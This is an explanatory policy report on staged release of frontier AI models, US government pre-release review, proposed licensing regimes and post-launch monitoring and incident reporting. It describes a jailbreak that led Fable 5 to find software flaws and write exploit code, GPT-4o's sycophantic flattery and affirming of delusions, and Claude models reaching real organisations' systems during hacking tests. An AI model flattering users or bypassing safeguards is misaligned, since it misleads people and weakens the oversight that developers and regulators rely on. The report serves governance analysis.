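Even so, a simultaneous release would not have been better. If attackers and defenders had received Mythos Preview on the same day, the maintainers would have been just as overloaded, and attackers would already have been searching the same code. The main losers were organisations that could repair their software but were not invited. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best available tools, but by June it had invited about 200.

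### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google followed a similar plan with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model went first to a selection of security teams and then more widely through Google's Fairwind Program, which has over 650 partners, including governments, hospitals, banks and telephone companies. Applicants undergo a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the model, and they must log its use and may not share access. Google said it wanted to adjust its safeguards further before a wide release, and it was taking part in voluntary US government testing.

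*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general availability on 10 November. The limited stage had lasted 13 days, slightly less than the average time maintainers took to fix a serious flaw found with Mythos Preview. If a partner had found and reported a flaw on the first day, a fix might have been ready by general release, but few users would have installed it by then.

Thirteen days is more useful for testing safeguards, which Google can change on its own. Some defenders may also start earlier than the announcements suggest. On 19 August, the security company Wiz used Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, to find flaws in the programming language PHP, almost two months before Google released Argon to the public.

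### Who gets the strongest models

When a developer stages a release by audience, only the developer and the organisations it chooses can use its most capable models. A bank with early access can use the model to find and repair flaws in its systems, while a smaller rival without access cannot. European finance and government leaders had to ask an American company for access to Mythos Preview. When Google restricted access to another security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July 2026, it did not publish how it selected partners, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. Partners may also hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access.

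A developer can't solve this by inviting everyone who asks, because each added partner raises the risk of a leak. If each partner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with 50 partners and 48 per cent with 650. A developer that hosts the model can cut off an intruder's access, so this risk is more a reason for logging and background checks than for keeping the list of partners very short.

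*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing the model, and the board could give access to people the developer would have overlooked. No such board chose the partners for Mythos Preview or Carbon. A board would need staff who can judge security risks quickly, since taking two months to agree on a list would use up most of the partners' head start.

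The objection is strongest when a restriction has no end date or published criteria, because a temporary precaution can then become a lasting commercial advantage. Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to release models of this class generally once its safeguards were good enough, but it would also decide when they were. In June 2026 the US government took part of that decision away from developers by restricting access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A neutral board could give more outsiders access, but it would not affect the developer's own use of the model, which starts before any partner gets access and is not delayed by any release plan.

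## Government review of AI models before release

In June 2026 the US government limited who could use three new AI models. The first restriction came ten days after President Trump signed an order making government review of such models voluntary. Officials have since tested models under an unpublished procedure, and several proposals would replace that procedure with a law.

### Executive Order 14409

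The government was already testing some models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, early access to their models.

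Trump then considered a longer review, under a draft order that gave the government 90 days with each model. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that he cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the draft could weaken America's lead in AI. The article calls the 90-day review mandatory, but IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* calls it voluntary, so it is unclear how much Trump gave up beyond 60 days of review time.

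He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describe a procedure with three steps:

1. A developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
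2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the trusted-access stage, so the public could wait longer than 30 days, although news reports often describe the period as the wait before public release. If the government had a model for 30 days and partners then had it for two weeks, the model would become generally available after 44 days.

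All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order may not be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders.

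At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. American export law can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

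The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The public evidence that this justified withdrawing the models is weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could also produce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached the same conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers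 during cybersecurity review* (2026), he said that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the action had a factual basis. The government may have had other evidence, but it published neither the letter nor its reasons.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic also warned at launch that some jailbreaks would probably succeed. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model, no current model could stay on the market.

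During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other partners should get Mythos 5, although the Commerce Department wrote in its letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

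### GPT-5.6 and the models after it

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model to about 20 customers instead. OpenAI said it had told the government which customers were taking part, while ABC News reported that the administration had approved them. The company objected that this kind of process kept its best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

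CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best model off the market, which gave it a strong reason to agree to a request. It probably had other reasons too, because Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

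Officials finished the written procedure, which they call the framework, by the 1 August deadline. They went through it with leading companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

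Meanwhile, the administration had added a second voluntary arrangement, a White House accord on "super intelligence" that six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

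Much less is public about how the government has handled individual models since July. Gemini 4 Carbon was in voluntary government testing when Google announced it in October. Google said it limited the model's release for 13 days to work on its own safeguards, so the delay is not evidence that officials held the model back.

### How the review works, as far as anyone outside knows

| | Under the order | In June and July 2026 |
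|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | CAISI |
| What they test | Hacking ability, against a classified threshold | Fable 5's safeguards; the tests of GPT-5.6 are not public |
| Who chooses early users | The developer and the government together | OpenAI, with partners the administration reportedly approved |
| What follows a bad result | No stated penalty | An export licence requirement for Anthropic, a request to OpenAI |

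The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, Trump's science adviser, the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and defence officials, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). CAISI will probably keep a role in testing, since Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

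The framework should also contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and leaks by government staff, because an agency that holds details of many unreleased models is an attractive target for spies.

Open-weight models were exempt from the framework in August, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering including them. The exemption is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, which makes review before release most valuable for these models.

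### Proposals for an approval system

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a full premarket approval system for the largest AI projects, modeled on how the FDA regulates drugs and the FAA regulates aviation. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. The FDA similarly controls both the start of a drug's human trials and its later sale.

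The two permissions would rest on different evidence. Before training, the regulator has only the developer's plans and its experience with smaller models, so it has to predict the new model's capabilities. Before deployment, it can test the model, but by then the developer has paid for training and may already be using the model. Salvador names several practical difficulties, including how to define readiness for deployment, get reliable results from experiments on models, and excuse safe models early so that the process does not delay them.

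Anthropic's plan of June 2026 has no permission stage before training. As Amodei describes it, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over an AI system
- automated AI research that speeds up the other three dangers

The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers might have more expertise, but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

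Amodei does not define an unacceptable risk, and any definition will produce mistakes. Suppose developers submit 50 models and two are dangerous. The tests catch a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly fail a safe one 5 per cent of the time. On average, the government would block 1.6 dangerous models and 2.4 safe ones, so most of the blocked models would be safe. A second test with independent errors would clear nearly all of the wrongly blocked models, which is a good reason to make a first refusal temporary and set a deadline for the retest.

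*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a broader law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the development of the most advanced models. Under this law, the government could also block risky training, which brings the plan closer to Salvador's.

### A waiting period inside the company

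The November outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule covers the developer's internal use of the model, not its public launch. The developer could sell the model to customers on the first day of the wait, and a developer that kept its model secret forever would still have to wait before using it for AI research.

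Amodei wants the limit because AI already does much of the work of building AI. If each model quickly produces a stronger successor, people may not have time to find out what has gone wrong with one model before it shapes the next.

The wait would delay a company by less than the full length of the wait, because the company could keep using its older model to work on the next one. Suppose the new model would let the company build its successor in 120 days, and the older model works at half that speed. During a 90-day wait, the company completes 45 days' worth of the work. It then needs another 75 days with the new model, for a total of 165, so the rule delays it by 45 days. If the older model works at only a tenth of the speed, the total is 201 days and the delay is 81. The delay is therefore longest when the new model would speed up research the most, which is when Amodei thinks a delay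 is most needed.

The rule would be hard for outsiders to enforce because they can't see which model a company's engineers are using. Embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees, could check. Anthropic began working with such evaluators in the autumn. The rule would also have to cover other companies. Otherwise, a rival could buy access to the new model on launch day and immediately use it to build a competing one.

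Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. The waiting period shows why this might work better, since a review that begins when a company asks to release a model is too late to control how the company has already used it.

### Testing the comparison with medicines and aircraft

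Amodei compares advanced AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He prefers the FAA as a model for the regulator. The comparison is a sound argument that governments may demand evidence before release, but it does not establish how well an AI regulator could judge that evidence.

Unlike a drug or an airliner, a general-purpose AI model has no defined use. People can use the same model to write a school essay or to search a bank's software for flaws. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by testing whether the model can do a few specific dangerous things instead of whether it is safe for every use. The four tests in Anthropic's plan do this, but they don't cover other harms.

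Outcomes are also harder to measure for AI models than for drugs or aircraft. Regulators count deaths among patients and crashes per million flights. The FAA expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can calculate whether a design meets that standard. If three independent systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in an hour, all three will fail together about once in a billion hours.

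Anthropic relies on several layers of safeguards, but multiplying their failure rates would not give the chance that all of them fail, because the layers do not fail independently. An attacker can use what they learn from defeating one layer against the next, and a single prompt may defeat them all. The rule of three, which drug trials use to estimate the highest likely rate of a side effect that never appeared, does not apply either. It assumes that future cases resemble those already tested, whereas attackers search for cases the testers missed. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This shows that such a jailbreak is hard to find, but it does not give the probability that someone will find one.

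There was also no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a scale with four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. If officials and Anthropic had already agreed on such a scale, they could have argued about the score before 12 June instead of after the models had gone offline.

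Approval also works best for a stable product. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, and an aircraft manufacturer needs permission for major design changes. Fable 5 came back after 19 days with a different classifier, so users no longer had quite the same product that testers had examined before launch. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools, which customers can add at any time. A regulator could let developers strengthen safeguards freely and require new tests only when they weaken a safeguard or add an important ability, but someone would still have to decide which changes meet that standard.

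Applicants' incentives differ even more. A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug it cannot sell, so it applies for approval and accepts the delay. An AI developer can use an unapproved model to write its own software and design its next model. Refusing a release therefore takes away less of the developer's gain, and it prevents less of the danger if the main risk comes from internal use. A foreign developer that publishes its model's weights may not apply at all.

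Finally, the agency needs expert staff. The FDA employs doctors and statisticians who can check a company's analysis, but much of the expertise in advanced AI is inside the companies. OpenAI's staff stayed in Washington to help with the review of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised the government engineers and computing power for tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provided no new money and left it unclear who would do some of the technical work. Such an agency may come to depend on the companies it reviews, as the FAA depended on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX. The plane's flight-control software could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people.

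Testing an AI model is more like testing an aircraft than a drug, because engineers can put a machine under stress without a comparison group. But aviation regulators mostly deal with accidents, and neither they nor drug regulators usually have to certify that a product will resist thousands of people deliberately trying to make it dangerous.

### Secrecy, favouritism and the missing law

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only and that its secrecy invites abuse. The administration could name the Republican Party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democrats, and nobody outside would know. It could also hold back one company's model while a competitor launched.

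Anthropic had reason to fear unequal treatment because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in February, during a dispute over military uses of AI. But the government also restricted OpenAI, though less strictly, and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. The center accepts that another administration might have acted against the models the same way. The public facts do not show favouritism, but the secrecy makes it impossible to rule out.

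Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the hacking tests would show attackers which abilities worry the government most and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. These risks do not justify hiding the deadlines, the method of choosing partners or the appeals process. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) notes that the order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from smaller AI companies, which may have to decide whether to join a procedure they have not seen.

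The legal basis for a block is also thin. Executive Order 14409 creates no power to stop a release, so the Commerce Department used export law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the likely authority, a 2018 act, lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have mostly used this power to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Applying it to every foreigner was new. The act also exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review.

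Defenders of the government can argue that existing law allowed it to act three days after a launch, while Congress might need years to write a better law. That argument supports an emergency power much better than it supports routine use. Anthropic, which lost the most from the June order, still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and open process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions with published reasons, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. Courts increasingly expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance, so a permanent licensing system would probably need a statute.

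A licensing requirement would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. Licensing may count as a prior restraint, which the Supreme Court allowed for films only under the strict safeguards of *Freedman v. Maryland*. Judges have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models. They may be more willing to protect published research, or text a person writes with a model's help, than the model's weights.

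thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes a critic of the June controls who wants to challenge such measures in court, and who thinks it should count for a lot that the technology is a language model. The same critic doubts that a victory would make all AI regulation impossible, because rules could still apply to the companies. A government that tests whether a model can write working attack software is also on firmer ground than one that objects to the model's political opinions. But officials who can delay a release in private could press for changes to those opinions too, which is another reason to publish the grounds for each decision.

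### Incumbents, China and risks outside the tests

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. The charge has some basis, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework that smaller companies had not seen. Testing could also burden smaller developers more. If a set of tests cost $5 million, it would use 0.05 per cent of a $10 billion development budget but 5 per cent of a $100 million one.

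A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, but not a newcomer that wants to train the largest models. A rule can protect the public even if its author profits from it, so it is better judged by whether it imposes requirements on newcomers that do not reduce risk, and whether public officials or the leading companies control the standards.

Delay may also help China. Stamos called the withdrawal of Fable 5 "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration wanted to win the AI race. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that a Chinese model matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests around the time the controls ended. Keeping foreigners away from an American model does little good if they can get similar abilities elsewhere.

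A 30-day review would reduce the American lead by less than this argument suggests, because developers can keep improving their models while the government tests them. One estimate put Chinese open-weight models six to nine months behind. If that is true of Chinese models in general, the review would use up 11 to 17 per cent of the lead even if all other work stopped. The waiting period for internal use would reduce the lead more, because it slows the research itself. Amodei therefore combines the waiting period with continued limits on chip exports and an attempt to coordinate with China on safety. If China did not slow down as well, American companies would lose part of their lead with each new model.

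A more basic limitation is that the classified test measures only hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might never count as covered. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as whether systems follow human values, towards security against attacks. Starting with hacking is defensible, since researchers already have useful tests for it and Mythos Preview had demonstrated the danger. CAISI's agreements with developers also extend to misuse and other national security risks, so officials may be testing for more than the order requires. But those agreements are voluntary too, and they do not let CAISI stop a release if a model fails.

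## Monitoring and withdrawing AI systems after launch

Officials who review a model before release check it for a few dangerous abilities. People discover most of its other faults by using it, and someone must then notice the pattern and have the power to act. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT tested whether this process worked.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat (2025), it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

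OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before launch. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Expert staff talked to the new version. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

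The automated results for OpenAI's update were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it decided to release it.

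A larger A/B test would not have helped, because flattery improves what the test measured. The training had the same weakness, since OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company thinks that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

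Users complained in public, and OpenAI's staff spent the weekend watching feedback and usage. Late on Sunday they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

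That is much faster than the FDA's change to the Vioxx label, which took 22 months. But this fault was unusually easy to find because it appeared in ordinary conversations and anyone could recognise it. OpenAI also ran every copy of the model.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an extra stage with volunteers for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes. These are sensible responses to the warning it had discounted, but OpenAI still decides alone whether a problem is bad enough to block a launch. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

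The restored version may have had serious faults too. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on 11 April, so the conversations in their lawsuit took place before the update. If their claims are right, OpenAI quickly removed an obvious fault by restoring a model with a more dangerous one that few people had noticed.

### What each source of evidence can reveal

| Source | Who sees it | What it misses | Privacy cost |
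|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's records of use | The developer and anyone it admits | Copies on other people's machines; what happens after a conversation ends | High, because the company stores private conversations |
| Automated classifiers | The developer | Misuse they cannot recognise; traffic they do not check | Moderate, because staff may read what the software flags |
| User complaints | The developer, or everyone if users post them | Harm that users enjoy or do not notice | Low, because users choose what to reveal |
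| Outside researchers | The researchers and their readers | What most other people ask the system | Low for their own tests, higher for conversations that users donate |
| Incident databases | Everyone | Harms that nobody reports | Victims' names may stay online for years |

The developer has by far the most evidence, but it may miss an incident in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search, conducted mostly by AI, of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests. The search found three cases in which Claude had accessed real organisations' systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left it online.

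The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's staff found them in August, while collecting records requested by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident from January. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as serious.

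Those transcripts came mostly from tests and training. Searching customers' conversations in the same way would intrude much more on privacy, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of what they send.

Classifiers reduce the intrusion but do not remove it. When misuse is rare, most of what they flag is harmless, as with the detector for GPT-2's text. If 100 of 100 million conversations are attempts to build a weapon, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, staff who check every flag will read about 1,100 conversations for each dangerous one they find.

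A classifier also provides no information about conversations it does not check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Counting the requests the classifiers blocked elsewhere would not have exposed this gap.

User complaints worked well against GPT-4o's flattery because it annoyed so many people. But someone whose chatbot confirms a delusion may be grateful rather than complain, and the person harmed may be someone else, as the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges happened in her case. Outside researchers can look for such faults by posing as vulnerable users, but they can't find out how often real users have similar conversations. European law lets approved researchers request data from large platforms, but the EU AI Act gives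 them no comparable right to AI developers' records.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of more than 1,000 incidents, drawn largely from news reports. It will probably include a death that leads to a lawsuit but not a loan application that software wrongly rejected. The count can also rise because journalists have become more interested in AI.

### How many people were exposed

As with drugs, a count of reports means little without the number of users, and for AI that number is seldom public. If 50 people report that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, the reporting rate is one in 10,000 with 500,000 people using it for personal advice and one in 10 million with 500 million.

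Developers have a commercial reason to keep detailed usage figures secret, because rivals could use them. They also don't know some of the figures themselves. When another company builds a product on a model, the developer may see only one business account, even if a million people use the product. People also use several accounts and several models, and companies change the model behind a product without telling anyone. When a model's weights are open, its developer can count downloads but not users.

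Even the total number of users is a poor measure of exposure, because it doesn't show how much each person used the system, whereas a drug prescription specifies the dose. The 500 million figure for ChatGPT includes both people who asked for one recipe and people who talked to it every night.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This estimate is useful for deciding how much effort to devote to such conversations, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made suicide more or less likely, since people who are already suicidal may turn to it for help. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar people who used it to different degrees. Developers could help, with almost no loss of privacy, by publishing how many people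 use each model version and how many hours they spend with it.

### Duties to monitor and report

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to have a monitoring plan and collect evidence on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 sets out what must happen after a serious incident, meaning one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

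1. The provider reports the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or probably did. The latest date is 15 days after it learns of the incident. This falls to 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law.
2. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.
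3. The provider investigates and corrects the problem. It may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of the report, and national authorities notify the European Commission immediately.

The third step could be important for hosted models, because a developer that hurries to replace a faulty version may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong unless it keeps a copy.

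The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, the date in Article 73. But the EU has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

| Rules | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Date of application |
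|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | 2 to 15 days | National authority | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models presumed to pose this risk above 10²⁵ training calculations | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
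| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

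For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice defines "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. Developers that sign it have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They also promise to give independent evaluators free access to their models for monitoring. Most of the leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused.

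California's law covers a narrower set of events. A developer must report theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model if any of these injures or kills someone. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Finally, it must report a model that deceives it to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

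Neither the GPT-4o update nor the break-ins during Anthropic's tests clearly fits any of these categories. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins anyway, but another company could probably have stayed silent. Limiting reports to disasters keeps their number manageable, but it leaves out near misses that could warn officials before a disaster.

California's reports are also confidential. The state does not have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how often developers have filed reports. The state's maximum penalties are also much lower than Europe's. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a penalty of up to about $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

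### AI medical devices

Monitoring of AI after launch is most developed for medical devices. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Each device has a stated purpose, and hospitals often learn later whether a diagnosis was right. Regulators also had a system for reporting harm from devices long before devices used AI.

A device can get worse even if nobody touches it, because the patients or equipment around it change. This is called drift. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, set out the conclusions of an expert group hosted by Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. They distinguish three kinds, where *X* is the information the device receives and *y* is the outcome it predicts:

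- **Covariate drift:** the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), changes. A speech test for early Alzheimer's disease, developed with native English speakers from one region, might wrongly flag people with other accents.
- **Target drift:** the frequency of the outcome, P(*y*), changes, as the rate of pneumonia did during the Covid-19 pandemic.
- **Concept drift:** the relation between the two, P(*y* | *X*), changes. If doctors lower the blood-sugar level at which they diagnose diabetes, the same test result can mean a different diagnosis.

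In one breast-screening study that Rotalinti and colleagues cite, a software update to the X-ray equipment slightly changed the images. The AI system stayed the same, but the share of women it recommended recalling for further tests tripled. At a clinic that normally recalls 300 of every 10,000 women, that would mean 900. Staff could notice such a rise within weeks. If the update had instead made the system miss cancers, staff would have seen fewer recalls but might not have learned of the missed cancers for years.

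Companies often correct drift by retraining the device, but regulators traditionally reassess a device after any significant change. A predetermined change control plan avoids a full reassessment. Before launch, the company and regulator agree which changes the company may make later, within what limits and after which tests. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

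Britain is less advanced. In February 2026, the MHRA discussed such plans with doctors, companies and researchers. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that British law does not yet formally provide for them and that nobody has put the regulator's general guidance into practice. One product discussed was Dermosight, which helps pharmacies decide which skin lesions need a specialist's attention. A plan might let Dermosight's maker retrain it on more images of adults. The participants thought that extending a device from adults to children would probably need a fresh assessment, as would any change that puts it in a higher risk class. They also thought that a plan should exclude changes whose effects the company cannot monitor.

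Small changes can add up. Suppose a plan allows each update to lower a cancer detector's success rate by up to one percentage point from the previous version. A detector that starts at 95 per cent could fall to 85 per cent after ten updates that all followed the plan. Comparing each version with the one the regulator first approved would prevent this. The participants agreed that regulators need to consider cumulative change, but were unsure when it should trigger a new assessment.

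Such small losses are also hard to measure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 94 per cent, a company would need about 8,100 cancer cases for each version, though fewer if it tested both versions on the same images. Eye2Gene, a research tool for inherited eye diseases, may never have enough patients for such a test.

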